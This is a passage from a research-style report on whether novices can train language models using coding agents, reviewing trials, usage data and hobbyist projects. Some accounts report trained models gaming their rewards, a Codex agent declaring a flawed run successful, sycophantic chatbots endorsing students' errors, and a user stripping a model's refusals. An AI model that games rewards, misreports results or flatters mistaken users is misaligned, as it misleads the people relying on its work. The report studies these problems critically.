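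Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times, but AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In the early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for the middle of that range lowers the gain to about 2. Researchers may also write code of little use, or spend more time coding because it has become fun. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion, and only Claude has checked the mathematics.

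Independent evidence points to an acceleration at Anthropic, though it concerns the company rather than the individual researcher. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a METR team examined the company for 11 weeks and concluded that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The team tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. Estimates of the pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative.

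Kwa's formula also shows why a multiplier can't simply be applied to beginners. Dividing output after AI by output before it cancels O, so the formula gives the same 2.83 for a researcher with excellent judgment and for one with very little. But if O is zero, output is zero however much code there is. Kwa assumes that AI adds nothing to O, which keeps the estimate for experts cautious. For a beginner, the main question is whether an agent can supply part of O, such as the choice of data and method.

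### Finished work and newer experiments

Studies that measure finished software find much smaller gains from AI than studies that measure code written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Autonomous coding agents raised the number of saved code changes by a cumulative 180%, but the gain in released software was much smaller. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps on app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, traced part of the lost gain at 718 firms to code reviewers, who needed more time and asked for more revisions. A beginner working alone avoids these delays only because nobody reviews the code.

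A US export control directive made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days in June 2026, and most of its users switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of them and found that the share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (interval −1.4 to +4.3). But more than 90% were merged anyway, and authors had merged 95% of a sample themselves, so this measure could hardly have shown the benefit of a better model. A beginner's claim to have finished a project is the same kind of evidence, because the beginner is also approving their own work.

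The newest controlled result uses a more demanding measure and a task close to training a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The researchers assigned them at random to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had an AI, so the pilot didn't measure how they would have done without one. But this also meant nobody had to work by hand, so a similar trial could include people who can't program.

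A trial in August 2026 included beginners. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) describes a registered one-day experiment with 6,806 employees of an IT firm based in India, 2,556 of them non-coders from departments such as sales and marketing. Participants had two blocks of three and a half hours, each with seven programming tasks, and hidden tests scored their code. The researchers first removed any task that the strongest available model solved on its first attempt when given the written assignment, so participants could not expect full marks just from pasting in the text.

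Developers and technical leaders could be assigned no AI, a weaker AI or a stronger one. The non-coders always got AI, because the researchers thought it unfair to make them program without it, and their score without AI was set to zero. Their whole score therefore counts as uplift. This is close to success uplift as defined above, except that a participant can earn partial credit for an unfinished task. The researchers also had the models attempt every task alone, so they can measure how much a non-coder adds to the agent. The registry entry contains the design but no results.

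### What carries over to a beginner

People probably misjudge their gains whatever their experience. If developers who knew their own projects could be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, a beginner's report that an agent "did it all" is weak evidence of success. However, a beginner would probably misjudge whether the trained model is any good, which they can check with a set of private questions more easily than developers can judge time saved without a comparison.

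The results also go out of date within months. AI tools slowed developers down in early 2025 but probably sped them up a year later, and in the November pilot a newer model nearly halved the time that an older one from the same year had needed. An estimate of what beginners can do should therefore name the driver model, and one based on the agents of early 2026 is probably too low by now. People may also need months to benefit fully from a tool. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), developers merged about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and twice as many only after about nine months. A one-afternoon trial could therefore miss much of what beginners would learn to do with more practice.

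The productivity gains measured in professional developers do not carry over to beginners, and neither do comparisons between junior and senior staff. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined randomised trials with 4,867 developers and found that code-completion tools raised the number of finished tasks by 26%, with larger gains for the less experienced. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports instead that only experienced programmers gained. Both compared people who could already program. Even the students tested in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) had been coding for about five years on average.

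A patient beginner with a good tutorial might train a model on one of rLLM's packaged tasks without a coding agent, so assuming that beginners have no chance without AI could credit the agent with help that came from the library. The error is likely to be small for a new agentic task, which no library has packaged, and larger for a simple round of SFT on a ready-made data set.

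## How much does the user's own knowledge still matter?

Nearly everyone in the trials of professional developers could already program, so those trials can't show how well people who can't program would do. Records of everyday use cover a wider range of people. The largest analysis of them so far, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

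### Expertise and success in Claude Code

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. It measured expertise in the task, not general ability. In Anthropic's examples, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which bookkeeping rules a script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong.

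The same model judged whether the person had achieved their goal and separately looked for evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes that matched the work, or the user saying that it worked. Anthropic counts a session as a "verified success" only if the model judged it successful and found at least one piece of hard evidence. A session may therefore not count if the user got what they wanted and left without saying so, which helps explain why even experts have low rates.

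Anthropic also looked separately at sessions that ran into trouble, meaning the transcript showed errors, failed tests, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. It counted a troubled session as abandoned if it failed without producing any code.

| Outcome | Novices | People with higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
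| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These rates come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, by users in the same broad occupational group. Most of the improvement is between novices and intermediates, and experts do only slightly better than intermediates.

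The link between expertise and success may be weaker than it looks, because both ratings come from the same transcript. A user whose session goes badly has more chances to look confused. A user who gives precise directions probably also runs tests and saves changes, which count as evidence of success. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code, and it sells the product it was studying. Experts' troubled sessions had about twice the estimated value of novices' and probably involved harder problems. Such sessions should be harder to rescue, so the difference seems more likely to hide part of the experts' advantage than to create it.

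Occupation made much less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software workers. Managers did slightly better than the software workers, though they may be more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied. The five-point gap stayed the same for seven months while both groups improved.

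These findings fit together if knowledge of the problem matters more than knowledge of code. Anthropic estimates that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A lawyer looking for contracts that lack a certain clause knows what the clause looks like and which exceptions are harmless, so the lawyer can check the list that Claude's Python script produces. A programmer without legal training could read the script but might not notice that it had missed half the contracts.

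However, people who use Claude Code outside the software industry are not typical of the public. Many work in business, design or science, and by late 2025 they had already chosen a tool that most people had never used. Their success is good evidence that a person can do well with it without a career in software, but weaker evidence that someone who has never tried to automate anything would succeed too.

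### Which kind of knowledge is machine learning experience?

Machine learning engineers know how to handle code, such as how to install a training library, split a job over several chips or fix a memory shortage. Coding agents already supply much of this knowledge. Engineers also understand the problem of training a model. They know that a model has to succeed sometimes before RL can improve it, that a rising reward may come from a flaw in the scoring, and that a test is worthless if its questions were in the training data. In Anthropic's terms, a person without this second kind of knowledge is a novice at the task even if they write good software.

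The newspaper archive project requires knowledge of both the archive and model training, and a user may have only one. The retired teacher from the earlier example may know that the ferry resumed in 1934 and stopped for good in 1958, so they would catch an answer key with 1931. But they may not know whether 52% is a good score or whether the coding agent should have switched methods. Their session would probably begin with expert instructions about the archive and novice instructions about the training.

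If the pattern in Anthropic's data also holds for training models, users could get most of the benefit from a working grasp of the subject, without becoming experts. That might mean little more than knowing which errors are common and how to check for them. Nobody can confirm this from the data, because none of the nine kinds of work Anthropic used to sort the sessions is model training. Results from data science, a closely related field, are less encouraging. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a study of students who used language models for data science homework, technical experience was the strongest predictor of success. Experienced students gave the model clearer context and divided the work into parts, while novices tended to use it only when they were stuck. Demonstrations and extra time taught students to write clearer prompts, but the students still struggled to evaluate the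 model's answers.

### What was left for experts to do

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes a trial with experts that shows how much work remains when the user does have the right knowledge. The trial was part of a study of CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents rerun the code of published research to see whether they get the published result. Five evaluators tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, a mix of award-winning machine learning papers and social science studies. Each evaluator worked on ten papers, five with Codex running GPT-5.4 and five with web search but no AI. Papers were assigned to evaluators at random, and every run had a three-hour limit.

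Working by hand took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 manual runs hit the time limit and none of the assisted runs did. The agent therefore also raised the share of runs that finished within three hours, from 80% to 100%.

In 19 of the 25 assisted runs, the agent did everything except start the rented machine and launch itself. In the other six, the evaluators' help ranged from a small suggestion to redirecting the work after a major error. One agent needed a long explanation of the task before it began. Another spent a lot of time on an approach that didn't work, then stopped to propose a different one, which succeeded once the evaluator approved it. The instructions told the agent to ask for help after two or three failed attempts at a problem. The evaluators found the agent useful for setting up the software in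 all 25 sessions and for running the code in 23.

None of the five evaluators was a novice. All had a master's degree in data science and experience reproducing research. They were also co-authors of the paper, so they may have wanted the agent to do well. A novice could probably have launched the 19 runs in which the agent needed no help, but would also have had to decide whether to believe the results. Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers for these papers, so the trial measured how long people took, not whether they were right.

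The agent's own confidence would not have helped a novice decide whether to trust its work. In separate runs on the benchmark, Codex agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, so a novice who relied on their ratings would have thrown away many good results. The ratings were also no better than chance at separating correct from incorrect work.

The task also left little room for the judgement that training requires. Each paper already specified the data, the method and the measure of success, and the evaluator knew which number the code should produce. This resembles starting and repairing a training job, the stages where coding agents do best. It does not test whether a person would notice that the method was wrong or that the agent was stuck on one method.

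### Do people who delegate learn to judge?

A beginner's first project might go badly for lack of judgement, but people normally acquire judgement by doing the work, and they may not if an agent does it for them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that could produce the correct code at any time. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

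The group with AI scored 50% on the quiz, and the group without it scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to supervise an agent. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain. The group without AI made more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin suspect is how that group learned to debug.

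How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. According to Anthropic's account of the trial, the four people who had the assistant write everything were the fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Four others kept asking it to fix their code. They were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored lowest, at 24%. Seven asked only conceptual questions and scored 65%. Two had the assistant write the code and then asked it to explain the code. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%.

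Two people are too few to establish anything, and the engineers chose how they worked. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such studies, lists the trial as one that randomly assigned access to AI but only observed how people used it. The most curious engineers may have asked the most questions, and they might have scored well anyway. The engineers also took the quiz only minutes after the task, so nobody knows whether the gap lasts.

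Balepur and colleagues found a similar result in July 2026 among students who used real coding agents. Each of the 54 students in the study built a small web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe, with either an agent that edited the files or a chatbot that offered only short, generic pieces of code. The agent users built better games in less time. Among them, prior skill did not predict how good the game was, but it did predict how well they understood their own code. As a group, agent users understood their code much less well than chatbot users did.

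The students then had to add features to their games with only the chatbot to help, and most of the agent users' advantage disappeared. One student said of the earlier task, "I didn't have to think at all." Those who approved the agent's changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions about their code correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes without reviewing them. The careful reviewers had also scored higher on a web programming test before they started, so the reviewing may not explain the difference.

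A beginner who delegates everything will therefore probably learn little about code, but they may not need to. The teacher with the archive can use an agent for the next project too, and has no reason to learn what Trio does. They do need to recognize when a result is too good to be true, and neither trial tested that skill. A beginner might develop it without opening the code, by reading the trained model's answers and asking the agent to explain the errors. Or they might finish three projects without discovering that test data had leaked into the training data each time, because nothing in the results revealed it.

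### Can better tools supply the judgement?

If practice with an agent doesn't teach beginners good judgment, better guidance might partly make up for that. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (Detjen, Finster et al., November 2026) tested this with 18 beginners. Most had a technical background, and they averaged one and a half years of machine learning experience. They had to plan an experiment to predict strokes from patient records. The researchers had planted faults in the data, including 100 duplicate rows and a column recording whether the patient survived for three months after the stroke. Only stroke patients have a value in that column, so a model that uses it can predict strokes perfectly in this data but be useless in a hospital.

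The participants planned the experiment with any help they liked, including ChatGPT, then revised their plans with mlguide, a tool that ranks suitable methods and cites published evidence for them. Their score for the overall plan, which measured whether they had the right steps in the right order, rose from 5.67 to 7.78. Their score on specific choices, such as how to split the data or which measure of success to use, did not improve significantly. The more experienced participants gained the most from the guidance.

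Everyone used the guide second, so some of the gain may come from having another half hour to think. Still, the results suggest that a beginner can get a professional-looking plan without being able to tell whether its choices are sound. In a second experiment, the participants did a simple machine learning task in both a no-code visual environment and an ordinary programming notebook. They enjoyed the visual environment more but did not report less effort when using it. Neither experiment used a coding agent or had participants train a language model.

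A conversational assistant could explain the choices, but it might also agree with a beginner who is wrong. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates, most of whom had taken only an introductory course, two small machine learning programs with four planted faults each. The students had 10 to 15 minutes to improve each program. They used a chatbot that went along with their mistaken ideas for one program and a chatbot that corrected them for the other. The researchers did not tell them that the chatbots behaved differently.

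Students achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one, which is indistinguishable from none. Results varied widely between students, but the difference between the chatbots was too large to be chance. Yet 71% of the students said they noticed no difference between them, and they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. A separate model that had seen the solutions told the corrective chatbot which of the student's beliefs were mistaken, an advantage that commercial chatbots lack.

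The study also suggests asking open questions as a precaution. In early trials, Bo and colleagues found that the two chatbots behaved much alike when a student asked a question such as what was wrong with the code, because it contained no belief to agree with. They had to encourage students to state their theories to bring out the difference. A beginner who asks "What could make this score misleading?" gives an agent less to agree with than one who writes "The score went up, so it's working, right?"

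*CoAutoML* (Starkova and Howley, 2026) is the study closest to a test of complete beginners. Its 16 participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning, and 13 had little or no coding experience. Each received a table of data and a task, such as predicting house prices or identifying iris species. They first filled in a form with the details an existing automatic training tool would need, and none of them could name the right measure of success. They then did the task with an assistant that asked questions in plain English, worked out the technical description and had another program write and run the code.

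The participants had their first trained model after a median of just under ten minutes. One got no model because of a system error, and another set up the wrong kind of task, predicting an exam score instead of a letter grade. Three thought the examples they entered to test the model were the data it learned from. Most participants entered only the two examples the program required. Afterwards, participants rated their confidence that they could do machine learning with the tool on their own at a median of 6 out of 7. The four who set up the grade prediction task correctly had models that were right 39% of the time.

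One participant said that the numerical scores meant little, but that the result became much clearer when the screen showed the model's prediction next to the expected answer. This slightly supports having beginners read the model's answers themselves. But the study had no comparison group, and the models were simple ones that learn from a table in minutes. The assistant also led participants through steps its designers had set in advance, while a general coding agent leaves the user to decide more of the order.

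### The trial that nobody has run

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have had novices train a language model with and without a coding agent. The registered experiment in India includes 2,556 non-coders, but it gives them programming tasks, and the students in the debugging study already knew some machine learning. Such a trial is feasible, and its design follows fairly directly from the weaknesses of the existing studies. It would need five groups.

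| Group | Who | Help | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Novices | Web search, tutorials, training libraries and a chatbot that can't run commands | What novices can already do |
| Agent | Novices | The same, plus a coding agent | Uplift from the agent |
| Agent and checklist | Novices | The same, plus two pages on common errors and how to check for them | Whether written advice can replace experience |
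| Agent alone | Nobody | A coding agent that gets only the opening request of a novice from the agent group | What novices contribute after the first message |
| Engineers | Machine learning engineers | A coding agent | How much experience still adds |

The group that works without a person is included because people don't always improve on the model they use. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models beat novices without them on seven of eight biology benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. But the models working alone often beat the novices who used them. If the same happened in training AI agents, a novice's later instructions would make the results worse, and the best advice would be to leave the coding agent alone.

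The comparison group gets a chatbot because people in studies without AI often use ChatGPT anyway. Balepur and colleagues used one for the same reason. The trial would then measure an agent's advantage over a chatbot, which is smaller than its advantage over no AI.

Each participant's task would be to turn an open-weight chat model that searches badly into an agent that answers questions by running several searches. The agent would search a collection of documents that has never been online, so that the model can't answer from memory. Participants would get no sample questions, answer key or scoring program. PostTrainBench supplies a scoring program, but writing one is probably where novices most need help.

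Each participant would have 40 hours to spend over four weeks and $500 for rented GPUs and calls to the driver model. That would let people leave jobs running overnight and recover from a failed attempt.

To measure the outcome, the organisers would write 400 questions that neither the participants nor their agents see. A participant succeeds if the trained model scores at least 10 percentage points higher on them than the starting model does in the same scaffold. If the starting model gets 40% right and the trained one 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so a useless training run would rarely pass by luck. Anyone who drops out should count as a failure, because METR's trial lost the people and tasks that depended most on AI. To keep the chatbot group from leaving, the organisers could promise them the coding agent afterwards.

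A trial needs more people to detect a smaller effect. If 5% of novices succeed with a chatbot and 30% with an agent, a trial with about 35 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 30% and 45%, which might be the gap between novices with and without the checklist, takes about 160 per group. A small trial could therefore show whether the agent helps, but finding out what experience adds would take a larger one.

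Two more measurements would take little extra effort. Before seeing the hidden results, participants should estimate how many questions their model will answer correctly, because a novice who knows the project failed is in a different position from one who believes it worked. Three months later, they should do a second project with the same tools and new documents. If the agent group succeeds more often the second time and the agent alone does not, the people have learned something from delegating.

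The organisers could keep the results current with little effort by rerunning the agent alone with each new driver model, using the saved opening requests. If the agent's success rate rose to that of the engineers, the user's own knowledge would no longer affect the result of this task, and the organisers would have little reason to recruit people again.

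## What do people who have tried it report?

Until someone runs such a trial, the closest evidence about beginners is what people write about their own projects, though most of these people could already program. Unlike in a benchmark, where researchers supply the task and the scoring, they had to choose a task, find data and decide what counted as success.

### People new to machine learning

The project closest to a beginner's is described in a tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site for people learning to code. Its author had built an educational app with AI tools and wanted a small model that could suggest craft projects from the materials a teacher has. Claude suggested which Wikipedia categories to download and how to filter out irrelevant articles. The author collected about 6,600 articles and had a local model write roughly 400 example requests and answers from them. The author then used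 LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-1.5B on an Apple laptop.

The author tested the trained model on 50 examples kept out of training. Every answer had the right format. But when the answer key named a particular culture as the origin of a craft, the model's answer matched only about 11% of the time, and adding Wikipedia articles to the prompt raised that to less than 14%. The author published no score for the untrained model, so the size of the gain from training is unknown. The answer key was also generated by a small model. The author writes that readers need no background in machine learning, but the prerequisites include basic Python, understanding log files and being comfortable weighing the options Claude presents.

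In *How I Grew a Digital Homunculus and Became a Neuro-Punk*, Artem X describes himself as an experienced programmer who had written Python and microcontroller code for years. He prepared by reading a textbook and training some small networks. Claude Code wrote almost all the code for his chatbot, which has 48 million weights. He trained it from scratch on about 1.7 million Russian conversations, in about 13 hours on a laptop. The chatbot greeted people politely but couldn't multiply seven by eight.

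He then tried to improve it with KTO, a method that learns from answers marked good or bad. The model reached 100% accuracy at telling good answers from bad ones on validation examples. But when he typed "Hello", it replied with broken sentences about life on Earth. Training had made both kinds of answer far less probable. The bad ones had dropped further, so the model's accuracy was perfect even though its writing became incoherent.

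The best-known newcomer is Felix Kjellberg, the YouTuber PewDiePie. Tom's Hardware describes him as never known to be particularly tech-savvy, though he had learned to code and owned ten GPUs before he trained a model. In early 2026 he published a video about using SFT to make a Qwen model with 32 billion weights better at programming. He spent months on it, according to The Express Tribune's *PewDiePie details DIY AI project that he claims rivaled ChatGPT*. A viewer's notes on the video, *I wish I never did this project*, list about 100,000 training examples, a first run that made the model worse and a final score of 39.1% on Aider Polyglot, a public coding test.

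Near the end, the score rose from 25% to 36% because Kjellberg repaired test programs that hadn't been running properly. Further training then added about three points. Meanwhile, Alibaba released Qwen 3, which scored 40% without any of this work. It isn't clear how much of his code an agent wrote.

In October PewDiePie presented Ajax, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with nine billion weights, tuned to handle email, calendars, web browsing and documents. Free Press Journal's *PewDiePie Says OpenAI Banned Him Twice While He Built Ajax* (2026) calls it a private, always-on agent. This is close to the case that worries supporters of a tool-only regime, in which someone outside the profession adapts an open-weight model to act for him. He also used a free tool to remove some of the model's refusals. He reports a success rate of about 90% on his own internal tasks (方, 2026, *網紅PewDiePie自製AI模型遭OpenAI兩度封鎖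 觸犯服務條款*), but without the original model's score on the same tasks, it is unclear how much the training added.

### First attempts at reinforcement learning

In *My first Vibe RL experience*, Raja describes a March 2026 project in which Codex trained Qwen3-4B to draw diagrams out of text characters, a task that much stronger models did badly. Raja already knew Prime Intellect's libraries and had free early access to its hosted GPUs. Codex wrote the reward function and the script that generated 7,200 practice requests, then watched the runs and stopped bad ones while Raja cooked dinner. It also suggested, without being asked, replacing the first target model with a faster one.

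The first run got almost the maximum reward within 82 steps, but when Raja opened the diagrams, they were a mess. Raja then had Codex write test cases for the reward function, corrected some by hand, and let Codex rewrite the function until it passed them. After several days the reward was again close to the maximum, and Codex reported that the reward function had no bugs and the run had succeeded. But Raja looked at the output and saw that the model was stacking all its boxes in one column, which left little to misalign.

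A new reward for using the width of the page fixed this, and the final model scored about twice as high as GPT-4.1 mini. That score apparently came from the reward functions the model had trained on, so some of it may still come from tricks that Raja hadn't spotted.

The most careful check on unseen tasks is in Balić (2026), *Trained Qwen to Write Clojure Better Than GPT-5.4 (Kinda)*. Balić worked with Claude to train Qwen to write Clojure, a programming language, and started one training run from a phone while watching a documentary. The training data were solutions that stronger models had written and that had passed automatic tests. Balić held out 111 tasks for testing and used function names to keep copies of them out of the training set.

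After SFT, the model with eight billion weights solved 42 of the 111 tasks (37.8%) on the first try. After four hours of RL it solved 47 (42.3%), a difference that chance could explain. A second RL run, which gave partial credit for code that loaded or passed a style check, reached 48.6%. Balić counts this as beating Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 45%, but on 111 tasks a score has a standard error of almost five points. The same recipe on a model with 30 billion weights reached 55.0%.

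The partial credit had a drawback that first-try scores don't show. With 16 tries per task, the smaller model solved 72.1% of tasks after SFT but only 64.0% after the second RL run. It had become more reliable at some solutions but no longer found some of the others.

The table compares the five projects that involved training a model and reported some kind of test.

| Project | Author's background | Model and method | Time | Test |
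|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft ideas for schools | Had built an app with AI tools | Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT | Not stated, on a laptop | 50 unseen examples, no score for the starting model |
| Russian chatbot | Experienced programmer, new to deep learning | 48 million weights, from scratch, then KTO | 13 hours for the main run, on a laptop | Validation examples, then chatting with the model |
| Text diagrams | Had used the RL libraries before | Qwen3-4B, RL | Several days | Apparently the training reward |
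| Clojure functions | Not stated, but fluent in the field's terms | Qwen3 with 8 and 30 billion weights, SFT then RL | Four hours for the first RL run | 111 unseen tasks |
| PewDiePie's coding model | YouTuber who had learned some programming | Qwen with 32 billion weights, SFT | Months | A public benchmark, rerun throughout |

None of these used rollouts with a series of actions, so they provide little evidence about agentic RL. Balić later turned the Clojure model into an agent without further training, using a scaffold that runs the tests and lets the model try again until an attempt passes.

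### Packages that let a coding agent run the training

Companies now publish the missing know-how as a "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts that a coding agent reads when it needs them. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The user names a model and a data set in one sentence. The agent checks the data's format, picks a GPU, shows the settings and estimated cost, and submits the job after the user agrees. In the company's example, tuning a model with 0.6 billion weights takes about 20 minutes and costs about 30 cents. The skill also covers GRPO.

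The company advertises the skill for models of up to 70 billion weights, but later in the same post it calls the skill unsuitable above seven billion. A reader pointed out the contradiction in the comments. More important for a novice, a skill like this mainly makes a job easier to start. The example ends when the finished model is online, and nobody tests whether it is better than the original. The post treats a steadily falling loss as the sign of a healthy run, but that can mislead, as it did in one of Fable 5's runs.

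Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Research* is more ambitious. It is a skill file for Tinker, the training service Balić used, with instructions for the agent to act as a researcher who replicates papers, chooses models, runs experiments and analyses the logs.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, went further in March 2026 by letting an agent experiment on its own. In his autoresearch project, as Garry's List explains, the human edits only a text file of instructions, while the agent edits about 630 lines of code that train a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes and checks how well it predicts unseen text. It keeps the change if the score improved and otherwise undoes it. One overnight run completed 126 experiments, according to VentureBeat.

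Some of the changes such a loop keeps will have looked good by luck, so it was useful that Karpathy then tested 20 of the agent's changes on a larger model. Fortune (2026) reports that the model trained 11% faster. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried the system on company data and announced a 19% gain after 37 experiments, but nobody outside Shopify can check that result.

A beginner could write the text file, but Karpathy supplied a working training program and a score that is hard to cheat. The model also learned only to predict text.

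### What experts did when nothing worked

Surya Narreddi, who comes from art and design, trained a model to write programs that paint watercolours. The project hints that people from outside engineering can manage reinforcement learning, though it isn't clear what part a coding agent played. An engineer at Hugging Face later tried to copy it. The engineer's account, *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026), begins with a long series of runs in which the reward stayed flat.

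Three experiments with the reward changed nothing. The engineer then tried a much easier task, with no painting and no judges, and found that the updates were too small. The LoRA weights were also applied to only ten of the model's 40 layers, because this model names its parts differently from most. Neither fault produced an error message. The software also gave a score of zero to paintings that had failed to render, the same mistake as punishing a model for a crashed container. This affected about 1.5% of rollouts overall and 5.2% in the worst run.

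This took an engineer at the company that publishes the training library, with runs that lasted 18 hours or more. A novice might well have blamed the idea and given up, or kept asking the agent for new reward functions. Shrinking the problem until a model could learn it was the useful step, and that advice is easy to pass on.

In January 2026, Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for QLoRA, a way to fine-tune large models with little memory, described his work on coding agents. His team at the Allen Institute for AI had just released SERA, a method for training such agents cheaply. He began working on them in 2024, before Claude Code existed, using an open-weight model with eight billion weights that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench.

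Dettmers started by reading records of the attempts. The small model was bad at copying. It would request a function from a tool, get the name slightly wrong, receive nothing and try something else. He changed the software to search for the closest existing name, and the solve rate went from 0% to 7%. Making sure that every tool call ended with its closing marker raised it to 14%. With similar repairs and no training, it reached 24%, one point below GPT-4o in the scaffolds of that time.

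A novice using one of today's agents could probably have found the copying fault by asking about it. The records showed calls to functions that didn't exist, and an agent told to read 20 failed attempts and explain each one would very likely have noticed them. The repair is a few lines of code. But a novice who wants to train a model will ask the agent to train it, and RL can't improve a model that never succeeds. The coding agents that Lim and colleagues studied rarely left their first training strategy, so they might not have switched to repairing the scaffold. Dettmers also measured how much scores varied by chance before he believed any gain, a habit he had learned from thousands of earlier experiments.

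His team's later discovery would have been much harder for a novice to make. By 2025, newer open models could copy names, but training data was scarce. The team took working software, picked a function at random and told a strong model that there was a bug somewhere downstream of it. There was no bug, but the model made sensible improvements anyway, and recordings of it doing so were good training material. To check the results, the team had a second attempt made from a description of the first and compared the two for overlap, without running tests. Generating 7,000 recordings took 19 GPU-days, and a model with 32 billion weights trained on them matched its teacher on that software.

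The team arrived at this method partly because they lacked the resources to check their data, and partly because a colleague who had done a lot of RL told them that training on incorrect data often works. A coding agent probably wouldn't have suggested it, and a novice would have had good reason to refuse. The method took experts more than a year to find, but now that it is public, a novice can run the team's software with a line or two of commands, without understanding why the method works.

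### Why published accounts overstate success

Beginners who succeed are probably much more likely to write about it than those who fail, since a failed weekend project makes a poor blog post and a poor job application. Artem X says he publishes his projects to get noticed by employers. As an invented example, suppose 100 novices try to train a model and ten succeed. If three in ten of the successful ones write about it, and one in 50 of the others, readers will find about three success stories and two failures. The success rate would look like 60% when it was 10%.

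A few people do publish failures. In *my experience training 0.6b qwen model to play wordle* (2026), a first-timer who had studied the theory describes a model that learned to cheat and then collapsed. But people can only report failures they have noticed. In *My model got punished for writing better*, Basha (2026) describes training a model for IT support at a hackathon in April and discovering a fault in the reward three months later, so an account written in May would have left it out.

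Authors also choose which result to put in the headline. The Clojure experiment failed by Balić's own first measure, but with 16 tries per task the smaller model solved 72.1% of the tasks, compared with 64% for GPT-5.4 in a single try. Balić points out that a tweet could have announced "8B beats GPT-5.4" and explains why it would mislead, but most people reading such a tweet would never see the explanation.

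People described as having "no experience" can have a good deal of relevant experience. Mello, the artist in *My first language model*, had Claude Opus 4.8 train a tiny model on a laptop to imitate Shakespeare, but had also worked at Anthropic and had already built a coding agent with Claude Code. Ethan Shen, the intern who did most of the early work on SERA, had never worked on coding agents before, but he had an impressive research background and Dettmers as a mentor.

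Accounts by real beginners are rare. No published account seems to describe someone with no programming experience using a coding agent to train a model for multi-step tasks and then confirming the gain on unseen tasks. Kjellberg comes closest with Ajax, but had months of practice and hardware that few people own.

That absence is only weak evidence that beginners fail, because some successes also go unreported. Someone who has tuned a model to sort their own email has no particular reason to write about it, and others have a reason to keep quiet. Downing (2026) reports in *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* that OpenAI closed Kjellberg's account twice for using its models' output as training data. A person who trained an agent in defiance of a tool-only regime would also be unlikely to post a tutorial.

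## What does a beginner need besides a coding agent?

Even if a coding agent does all the engineering, a beginner still has to pay for computing time, find tasks to train on and use services whose owners permit the work. Kjellberg owned ten GPUs, spent months on his projects and lost his OpenAI account twice.

### What a small project costs

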